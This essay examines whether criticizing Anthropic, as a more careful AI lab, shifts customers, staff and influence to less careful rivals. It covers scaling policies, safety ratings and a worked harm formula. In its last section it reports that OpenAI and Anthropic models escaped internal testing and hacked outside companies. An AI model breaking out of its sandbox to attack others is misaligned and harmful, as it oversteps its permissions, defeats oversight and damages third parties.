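# Does Criticizing Careful AI Labs Help Reckless Competitors?

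## The labs, their critics and how the dispute arose

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, presents itself as more cautious than its competitors. Many of its loudest critics also want AI development to be more cautious. They accuse the company of breaking its safety promises, or of building a dangerous technology at all. Other people with the same fears think this criticism backfires by causing Anthropic to lose customers, staff, money or political influence to less careful companies. People could make the same argument about any developer with a better safety record than its rivals, but the dispute has mostly been about Anthropic.

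A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day, and the biggest are now large businesses. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as Anthropic's biggest rivals among companies with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large models. Chinese developers dominate open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The rankings change fast. At the end of October 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* (2026) that Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on a benchmark index only two weeks after Google's previous model came out.

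A careful lab is a frontier lab that takes a greater number of costly safety measures than its rivals. The label is comparative, so a careful lab may still be unsafe. A reckless competitor is a rival that takes markedly fewer of these measures. People who worry about helping reckless competitors usually mean xAI, Meta or Chinese developers, though each example is debatable. Safety criticism is when people who want AI to be safer publicly criticize a lab for endangering people or breaking its safety promises.

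### Why people with the same fear disagree

Both sides of this dispute think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps one that kills everybody. Developers might build a system more capable than themselves that pursues goals they never intended, or somebody might use a system to make a biological weapon. The two sides disagree about what to do about companies whose leaders say they share the worry but build the systems anyway.

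People's opinions of Anthropic tend to depend on how hard they think it is to make AI safe. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can avert it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If they are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. In his view, a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation needs.

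People also disagree about whether anyone could stop the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise, and he does want the industry to slow down. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that lab leaders usually defend their work by saying they cannot stop the race but can race more safely than the competition. Soares is not sure whether that makes the work moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes it on also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem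 to force it.

Many people who work at the labs are worried about AI. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. A copy of the signature list saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some people take jobs at these companies because they think the important safety work happens there, while others think that taking such jobs contributes to the AI race.

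### Anthropic's founding and the race to the top

Dario Amodei, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues (nine, according to Longterm Wiki), and they started Anthropic in 2021. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

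Anthropic's founders had done as much as anyone to start the AI race. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Anthropic says that, partly because of this result, the team then led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Critics and admirers of the company both cite this history, but to support opposite conclusions.

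Safety advocates backed Anthropic early. On 28 May 2021, before it had a product, the company announced its first large funding round, of $124 million. According to the online account *Neuron Makers*, the lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who co-wrote the original Skype and then spent his fortune on work against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. Well-known people in the safety community recommended Anthropic's jobs to engineers.

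Part of the attraction was research that seemed impossible elsewhere. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it would also have to come from large models. By this reasoning, anyone who cared about safety needed to have large models. Amodei made a similar case in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, calling the dangers "an empirical question" that requires building and studying powerful systems. Anthropic conceded that this kind of safety research could speed up the deployment of the technology it was meant to make safer.

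Supporters also hoped for restraint, and at first Anthropic showed some. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter gave the company "a fair bit of credit" for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, since an earlier release would probably have brought it investment and attention. The commenter still found the race worrying, and another wanted Anthropic to make slowing it a top priority.

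Anthropic's larger justification for existing is the theory that a careful lab at the frontier pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices, which it calls a "race to the top." Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values an instruction to "ignite" such a race. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, each lab cuts safety because it expects the others to do so. Amodei grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he presents the race to the top as a strong counterweight.

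According to the theory, other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its detailed analyses of risk should help the public and governments oversee the industry. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices or lose recruits. Amodei writes that many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

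Amodei argues that the overall risk from AI can be lower with Anthropic than without it. He says the race to the top is not a plan to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field, and he calls this "a real tension" that Anthropic has handled imperfectly. The theory depends on Anthropic being attractive to recruits, customers and the press, and public criticism could make it less attractive to them.

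### Responsible scaling policies and system cards

Two kinds of document come up constantly in arguments about whether a lab keeps its word. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if they met safety standards. Six months later, in September 2023, it published its responsible scaling policy, a set of voluntary rules that require stronger safeguards when a model's dangerous abilities pass certain thresholds. For instance, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, the company must have stronger security and stronger filters against misuse. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

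Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's policy as the first of its kind and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It also had an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in the second version, that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent ones.

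On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment. It argued mainly that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the more demanding future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has since revised the policy further, clarifying in one revision that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026.

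A system card is a report on a model's testing that the developer publishes with the model. It usually covers the threats the developer considered, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the safeguards. Companies disclose some uncomfortable findings in these reports. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic recalled writing in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not. Since the February rewrite, Anthropic has also committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports go further than system cards because the company must assess the overall level of risk and explain why it decided to go ahead.

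### From forum posts to an organized campaign

In 2024 and 2025, safety criticism of Anthropic appeared mostly in posts and comments on related sites and the forums of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Writers there complained that the company had let early supporters believe it would not push the frontier, then released models that did. The rewrite of February 2026 gave them a new and concrete complaint. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that drew 159 million views. Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this time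 key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. In October, critics went through a draft federal AI bill of Anthropic's that had leaked to the press. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 18 November, with Anthropic's shares about to start trading, critics from several camps joined in the MisAnthropic Statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

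Anthropic's critics want quite different things from it. Some want better conduct and could praise the company if they saw it. These critics include policy researchers, watchdog groups such as The Midas Project, and independent writers. Their complaints tend to be specific. Williams and Freund came round to a fairly positive view of the new scaling policy, but they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, attacked the company for circulating the leaked bill, which would have overridden a good deal of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language, as policymakers wanted, and left out some of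 what the company wants passed.

Some critics want to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI, an international protest group with a separate American organization, wants governments to impose a halt everywhere, and Soares's institute takes a similar position. They argue that if nobody knows how to build such a system safely, better safeguards at one company do little to solve the problem, and that company's good reputation may even do harm by making the work look respectable. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, has argued directly against sparing Anthropic from criticism.

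Many of Anthropic's opponents instead think that the danger is overblown, or that the company exaggerates it to hold back competitors. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning of extinction when it spread. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Axios found that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline to sign. Some observers then accused it of favouring a ban on Chinese models to protect its own sales. Amodei replied, in a post quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He had tried to reassure Washington the year before, writing in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's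 commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI.

People who warn that criticism helps reckless competitors are addressing the reformers and the pause campaigners. Both want less danger from AI, so they would have a reason to hold back if their criticism added to it. An investor in a rival company has no such reason, and neither does an official who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense.

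## The argument, premise by premise

Nobody seems to have published a complete version of the argument that criticizing careful labs helps reckless competitors. Supporters usually defend one part of it, often while defending something else, such as Anthropic's decision to build frontier models at all. Opponents are the most likely to state the whole argument, because they want to answer it. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore reports that people ask her, "Why are you attacking Anthropic if there are more evil AI companies?" She adds that many Twitter users suggest she go after xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead.

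Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends several of the premises below but does not conclude that critics should hold back. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things the company had done that he thought were hard to reconcile with its warnings. In a long reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that "something would be wrong" if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

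Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Labs differ in how careful they are, and it matters which of them leads.
2. Safety criticism costs its target something, such as customers, staff, money or influence.
3. It costs careful labs more than it costs reckless ones.
4. What a careful lab loses goes to reckless competitors.
5. The good that criticism does is too small to make up for this.

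If all five premises are true, people who want AI to be safer should avoid attacking careful labs in public. Criticism could help reckless competitors even if every lab were equally easy to hurt, but the argument needs premise 3 to explain why criticizing every lab equally wouldn't solve the problem. If careful labs suffer more from the same words, even fair criticism shifts business towards reckless ones.

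### The case for each premise

Premise 1 has the most defenders. Amodei argues that when many companies and countries can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Whether somebody can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

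Amodei also gave Calvin a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year. It supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular. It put strict biological filters on its models, delayed the release of its model Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were large sacrifices, though he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them.

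These examples support the claim that labs differ. The claim that it matters who leads needs further support, and for this Amodei relies on the race to the top, which he told Calvin is "hugely more effective" when the company attempting it is at the frontier. If so, a careful lab that falls behind loses its own customers and also some of its influence over every rival's conduct. Anthropic makes a similar case in the constitution it wrote for Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes its description of the company as "a calculated bet" on having safety-focused labs at the frontier.

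*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contains the fullest list of defences of Anthropic's strategy, although CA23 rejects the strategy. CA23 believes Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and spend its lead on safety research. Anthropic would then let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step such as using a superintelligence to stop anyone else from building one.

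CA23 calls this plan "deeply flawed" but offers six points in its favour. Two support premise 1: Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's do, and the company has probably caused competitors to improve some of their safety practices. A third is that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. The other three are reasons to let Anthropic have so much power. Hardly anybody else has a fully worked-out plan for getting humanity through safely. If there is almost no risk of AI pursuing goals its makers never intended, the plan might even be the best one available. And people today are not very moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power itself.

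Ivan Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, also defends Anthropic less than his title suggests. Vendrov, who used to work there, says the company has made serious sacrifices and that many of its people sincerely pursue the good. But he thinks the organization as a whole gathers as much power as it can while still being seen as the good guys, or at least as no worse than Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He compares this to the way people defend empires, as when they argue that the American invasion of Iraq was justified, despite causing hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths, because Saddam Hussein's regime was more evil. The comparison shows a limit of premise 1, since having a better record than a rival does not show that a particular decision was right. A critic can accept that Anthropic is the most careful lab and still object to a promise it broke.

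The best support for premises 2 and 3 comes from the critics. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". If it is right that a reputation for safety brings in money and staff, then damaging that reputation should make both harder for Anthropic to attract, while a company that never had such a reputation has less to lose.

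Anthropic, as Vendrov describes it, cares a great deal about looking good, so criticism should hurt it but should also get it to behave better. Anyone who uses this sensitivity to support premise 3 therefore has to explain why it does not undermine premise 5. One possible explanation is that some critics, such as the pause campaigners, ask for things the company will never do. Criticism of that kind could make it lose staff without improving its conduct.

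Anthropic relied on something close to premise 4 when it dropped its pause commitment, arguing that a lone pause could give rivals the lead. It made the same point in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), while saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". The point is plausible, but it concerns a lab that leaves the race, and criticism usually threatens a lab with much smaller losses. A customer who cancels a Claude subscription might move to a reckless competitor, or to OpenAI or Google, or might just use less AI. An engineer who resigns might join a nonprofit. Economists use "diversion" for the share of a company's lost business that goes to a given rival. The term also works for staff and influence, and premise 4 is the claim that diversion to reckless competitors is high.

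Elmore rejects this whole way of thinking. She accuses Anthropic of "selective counterfactuals" because it assumes that its own AI crowds out AI built by worse people, but ignores what it could do to stop anyone from building superintelligence. She also worries that critics who follow the advice to spare Anthropic would end up helping it win the race. If her movement attacked only xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind and all three fell, Anthropic would be the only one left.

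Premise 5 has the weakest support in print. None of these writers tries to show that criticism of careful labs does little good. Amodei even gives some evidence against the premise. He told Calvin that some items on his list were mistakes by Anthropic and that the public benefits when people scrutinize frontier companies. His admission doesn't show that Anthropic changed anything, but critics who correctly identify mistakes are at least doing something useful.

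### Customers, policy voice and incentives

People who say that criticism backfires may be worried about different losses. In the commercial version of the argument, a careful lab loses customers, investors or employees to rivals. This version is the easiest to test, because people can count revenue and resignations.

Another version concerns policy voice, a company's ability to get legislators and officials to listen to it and believe it. Vendrov writes that when he worked at Anthropic, its policy staff explicitly aimed to make it the US government's most trusted adviser, "the de-facto Department of AI". He finds this alarming and calls it a bid for a major share of imperial power. Someone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals would think that position worth protecting, because officials who stop listening to Anthropic might listen to Meta or Nvidia instead. But they might also listen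 to an independent scientist, and then no competitor would gain.

A company can succeed commercially and still be isolated in policy debates. In July 2026, *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as the odd one out in nearly every fight over AI policy, from open-weight models to its conflict with the Pentagon. Anthropic was also the most valuable startup in the world. Its sales are therefore little evidence that criticism has left its influence in Washington unharmed, and its troubles there do not show that customers are leaving. But if CA23 is right that commercial success helps a company influence policy, a large enough loss of business would eventually weaken that influence too.

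The value of that voice depends on how the company uses it. Lansing points out that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Elmore thinks most of the company's private lobbying is the same as its rivals'. If she is right, officials could stop listening to Anthropic with little harm to AI safety.

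In the incentive version of the argument, rivals see what happens to a company that speaks openly about danger and learn to keep quiet, even if nobody switches labs. *The MisAnthropic Statement* shows why they might. It opens by recalling Anthropic's own warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, then contrasts that warning with the company's conduct. The signatories could not have drawn that contrast if the company had never warned anyone. Even if Anthropic ignored the criticism, a rival's lawyers could still decide that the next alarming test result should stay private.

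But critics attack evasiveness too. In September the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares, writing as So8res, complains that Amodei changed the subject by insisting that the departing researcher Jacob Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately. An executive who followed both episodes might conclude that candour is dangerous, or that dodging the question is no safer.

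### A worked example

Simple arithmetic helps show what the disagreement depends on. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them. A "unit" of AI activity could be a share of customers' spending, research staff or computing power. Suppose each unit does 75 points of harm at the careful lab, 85 at a middling lab and 100 at a reckless one.

Now suppose that criticism makes the careful lab lose *L* of its *N* units. A share *p* of the loss goes to middling labs and a share *q* to reckless ones. The rest disappears, because some people use less AI or stop building it. The careful lab may also respond to the criticism by reducing the harm from each unit it keeps by a fraction *s*. The change in total harm is then

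$$\Delta H = L\,(85p + 100q - 75) \;-\; 75\,s\,(N - L)$$

The first term is the effect of activity moving between labs, and the second is the harm the careful lab prevents by reforming. The table shows four worked cases, with *N* = 30 wherever the lab's size matters.

| Effect of the criticism | Working | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| The lab loses 1 unit: 75% goes to middling labs, 25% to reckless ones | 63.75 + 25 − 75 | +13.75 |
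| The lab loses 1 unit: 60% goes to middling labs, 20% to reckless ones, 20% disappears | 51 + 20 − 75 | −4 |
| The lab loses nothing and becomes 1% safer | −(0.01 × 75 × 30) | −22.5 |
| The lab loses 1 unit, none of which disappears, split as in the top row, and becomes 1% safer | 13.75 − (0.01 × 75 × 29) | −8 |

In both of the cases without reform, middling labs gain three times as much as reckless ones. Harm rises in one case and falls in the other only because a fifth of the lost activity in the second case disappears instead of moving to a rival. With this split between rivals, harm falls once more than about 15.5% of the lost activity disappears. That threshold would rise only to 25% even if all the activity that moved went to reckless labs. Most discussion of premise 4 is about which rival gains, but it matters just as much whether some of the activity goes to no rival.

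Reform has a large effect in this example because it applies to all the activity the lab keeps, whereas diversion affects only the activity it loses. If criticism makes the lab 1% safer, the lab can lose about 5% of its activity to rivals, in the same three-to-one split, before total harm goes up. The argument for holding back is strongest when criticism drives away many customers and changes nothing.

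The result also depends heavily on how careful the lab is. Suppose its harm per unit is 50 instead of 75. Losing one unit to rivals then adds 38.75 points of harm, while making the other 29 units 1% safer prevents only 14.5, so the criticism increases total harm. When a lab is already safer, each unit that moves to a rival adds more harm, and critics have less left to fix.

Elmore, who thinks Anthropic is arguably the worst of the labs, would presumably choose a number above 100. At 110, moving one unit from Anthropic to its rivals in the same split reduces harm by 21.25, so there is no reason to spare the company. Some of Anthropic's admirers would choose a number below zero, because they think its work makes everyone safer. For them, Anthropic losing a unit does harm even if no rival gains it. Much of the disagreement over whether to criticize Anthropic is probably about this number.

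The incentive version needs another term because it concerns how rivals behave with the activity they already have. Suppose middling labs hold 50 units of activity and reckless labs hold 20, and together they cause 6,250 points of harm. If rivals respond to the treatment of Anthropic by becoming 1% less careful, harm rises by 62.5 points, nearly three times the reduction from Anthropic becoming 1% safer. If the treatment instead frightens rivals into being 1% more careful, harm falls by the same amount. A small effect on rivals can therefore outweigh the entire effect on the criticized lab, and outsiders would find the effect on rivals hardest to measure.

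### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every unit the same, so it gives no special value to a lead. In practice, a lab that is ahead can stop for a while. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, until at least January because of safety and security concerns. A company struggling to catch up might find such a delay much harder, so the business that keeps a careful lab in front could be worth more than the average unit.

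How much a lead helps depends on its size. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead time to use when it matters most. Critics could easily erase a lead that small, but it would also leave little time for safety research. Defending the lead can also become an excuse for racing. Calvin's list included a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that one better. Only one company can be first, but any rival could say the same thing.

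The formula also leaves out a tension Amodei admits to, that a careful lab's lead speeds up the whole field. Calvin also complained about $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei considers these ordinary business. But if OpenAI and Google move faster because Anthropic is close behind them, Anthropic is responsible for some of the harm at those companies, and a weaker Anthropic might slow all three down.

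Thresholds are another problem for the formula, which adds up harm smoothly, whereas the catastrophes that worry both sides might come from a single model. A lab could lose a tenth of its customers with no effect on safety, then lose a few more and be unable to afford the computing power to stay at the frontier. Or a disaster might require only one developer to release a sufficiently dangerous system without safeguards. The danger would then depend on how soon the least careful developer could build such a system, and ordinary customers switching labs would matter only if their money made that happen sooner.

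The largest omission may be regulation, which can change how every lab behaves at once. In the example, the labs do 8,500 points of harm in total, so a law that made each of them 1% safer would prevent 85. That is more than six times the harm from one unit moving from the careful lab to its rivals. Elmore believes that Anthropic's good reputation makes such laws harder to pass, because many people feel they cannot oppose an industry that is not entirely bad. Amodei believes that the company played a key role in passing SB 53 and other state laws. If he is right, critics who deprive Anthropic of its influence on policy could lose far more than they gain from any reform at the company. If Elmore is right, damaging Anthropic's reputation is one of the more useful things critics can do.

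## How different the labs are in care

People who argue about Anthropic often don't distinguish between being more careful than its rivals and being careful enough. The argument for holding back criticism requires only that Anthropic be more careful than its rivals. If a customer leaves Anthropic for a lab that takes fewer precautions, the risk goes up even if both labs are far too careless. Many critics would agree that Anthropic is more careful and still call it dangerous.

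In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, ranked Anthropic first for safety among nine AI companies. In November its chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which charges that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". David Krueger, one of the seven experts who had graded the companies, signed it too. Their signatures were consistent with the ranking, since Anthropic had come first with a C+.

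### The ratings

The ranking comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety here means being prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Academics and policy experts from outside the institute gave the labs letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards and could choose how to weigh the indicators within each domain. The institute averaged these grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

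The table compares these scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and also gives the 2026 grades for existential safety.

| Company | December 2025 score | July 2026 score | Change | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | D |
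| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
| Mistral (France) | not rated | 0.33 | n/a | F |

Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI, about the difference between a C+ and a B-, and 0.65 points higher than Google DeepMind. The largest gap between adjacent labs in the table is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. The Chinese labs score 1.8 to 2.2 points below Anthropic, and xAI scores two full letter grades below it.

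Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for some rivals than for others. The average of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores is about a quarter of the way down from Anthropic's score to xAI's. In the worked example, middling labs were 40% of the way from careful to reckless, so by these scores the example somewhat overstated the harm of losing a customer to OpenAI or Google. But the reviewers graded the labs' practices, and nobody knows how to convert those grades into amounts of harm.

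The gap between the top labs also depends on which risks matter most to the reader. Both sides of this dispute fear a catastrophe, so they should care most about existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy", and graded them above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. In its summary of the reviewers' comments on risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute warns of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If that is right, the premise that Anthropic is more careful is weakest for the risks that make people want to protect it.

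The order at the top has been stable. The institute's first index, in November 2024, covered six companies. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic came first with a C, the other five got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed. The top three kept their places from December 2025 to July 2026, and their scores barely moved. OpenAI's scorecard grade slipped from a C+ to a C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points.

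The lower places are less settled. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. But in December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so xAI's fourth place meant little. The lower scores have since spread out, and Meta's is now about twice xAI's. People who list "xAI, Meta or Chinese labs" as the reckless competitors are grouping companies that reviewers now rate quite differently.

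Another nonprofit, SaferAI, rated the companies' risk management in 2025 and also put Anthropic first, but only narrowly. It scored Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated no company better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both done better in its October 2024 round. These ratings are not entirely independent of the index, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in the index's safety frameworks domain.

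All these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It can't see how much a company spends to protect its models from theft, and it concedes that it may undervalue safety culture. Answering the institute's own survey is one of the 37 indicators. Five companies answered, and xAI did not, for the first time. A very careful but secretive lab would score badly. Anthropic has the top grade for information sharing, so the method probably exaggerates its lead somewhat.

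Gaps in disclosure can also hide good work. Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, and the reviewers complained that no company had run them on the flagship models in the index. But in October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in such trials for biological weapons. Both statements could be true if the trials involved other models or took place after June.

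*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. Direct tests of models give at least a rough check. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that leading models differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models do worst. This fits the low scores of the Chinese labs, since Chinese developers dominate open-weight models.

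### Anthropic's record

The case for calling Anthropic careful rests mainly on things it did to its own disadvantage. The clearest example is probably its delay of Mythos, a model so capable that a company that cared only about sales would have wanted to sell it at once. According to the institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50.

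Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Mowshowitz, going through the list of sacrifices that Amodei gave Calvin, adds that Anthropic still supports controls on exports to China, while OpenAI has stopped supporting them. Anthropic has also put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of these acts was a "nefarious scheme", though Amodei himself pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

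The case against Anthropic starts with its responsible scaling policy. Critics had complained for years about quiet changes to it. Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current one, and had weakened its promised protection against theft by insiders. The February 2026 rewrite went much further and removed the commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute now advises Anthropic to reverse that change and "restore credibility of commitments".

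One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the company's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in December to a B- in July. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell why. The reviewers praised the framework's detailed thresholds and threat modelling, and its provision for outside reviews of risk reports, so a company can apparently get a better grade for a more detailed policy even if it promises less.

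Calvin also criticizes Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework". He says that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework sets no binding rules for how the company uses models internally. Internal use matters because a model can do damage, or help build its successor, before any customer sees it. Amodei defends both the compliance framework and the February rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

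The reviewers found that Anthropic's competitors had retreated too: OpenAI had made some of its requirements depend on what competitors do, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had backslid on its own commitments. So Anthropic's dropping its pause commitment doesn't show that it has fallen behind its rivals, but it does make the comparison less reassuring. If a careful lab may relax its rules whenever a competitor lacks similar ones, the least careful lab partly determines how careful the others are. The difference in care between labs could then disappear when competition is fiercest, which is when Anthropic's supporters most want it.

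The labs share other failures. In *AISN #78*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. None of this affected the July grades, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence in June. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's response. The company told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the letter back.

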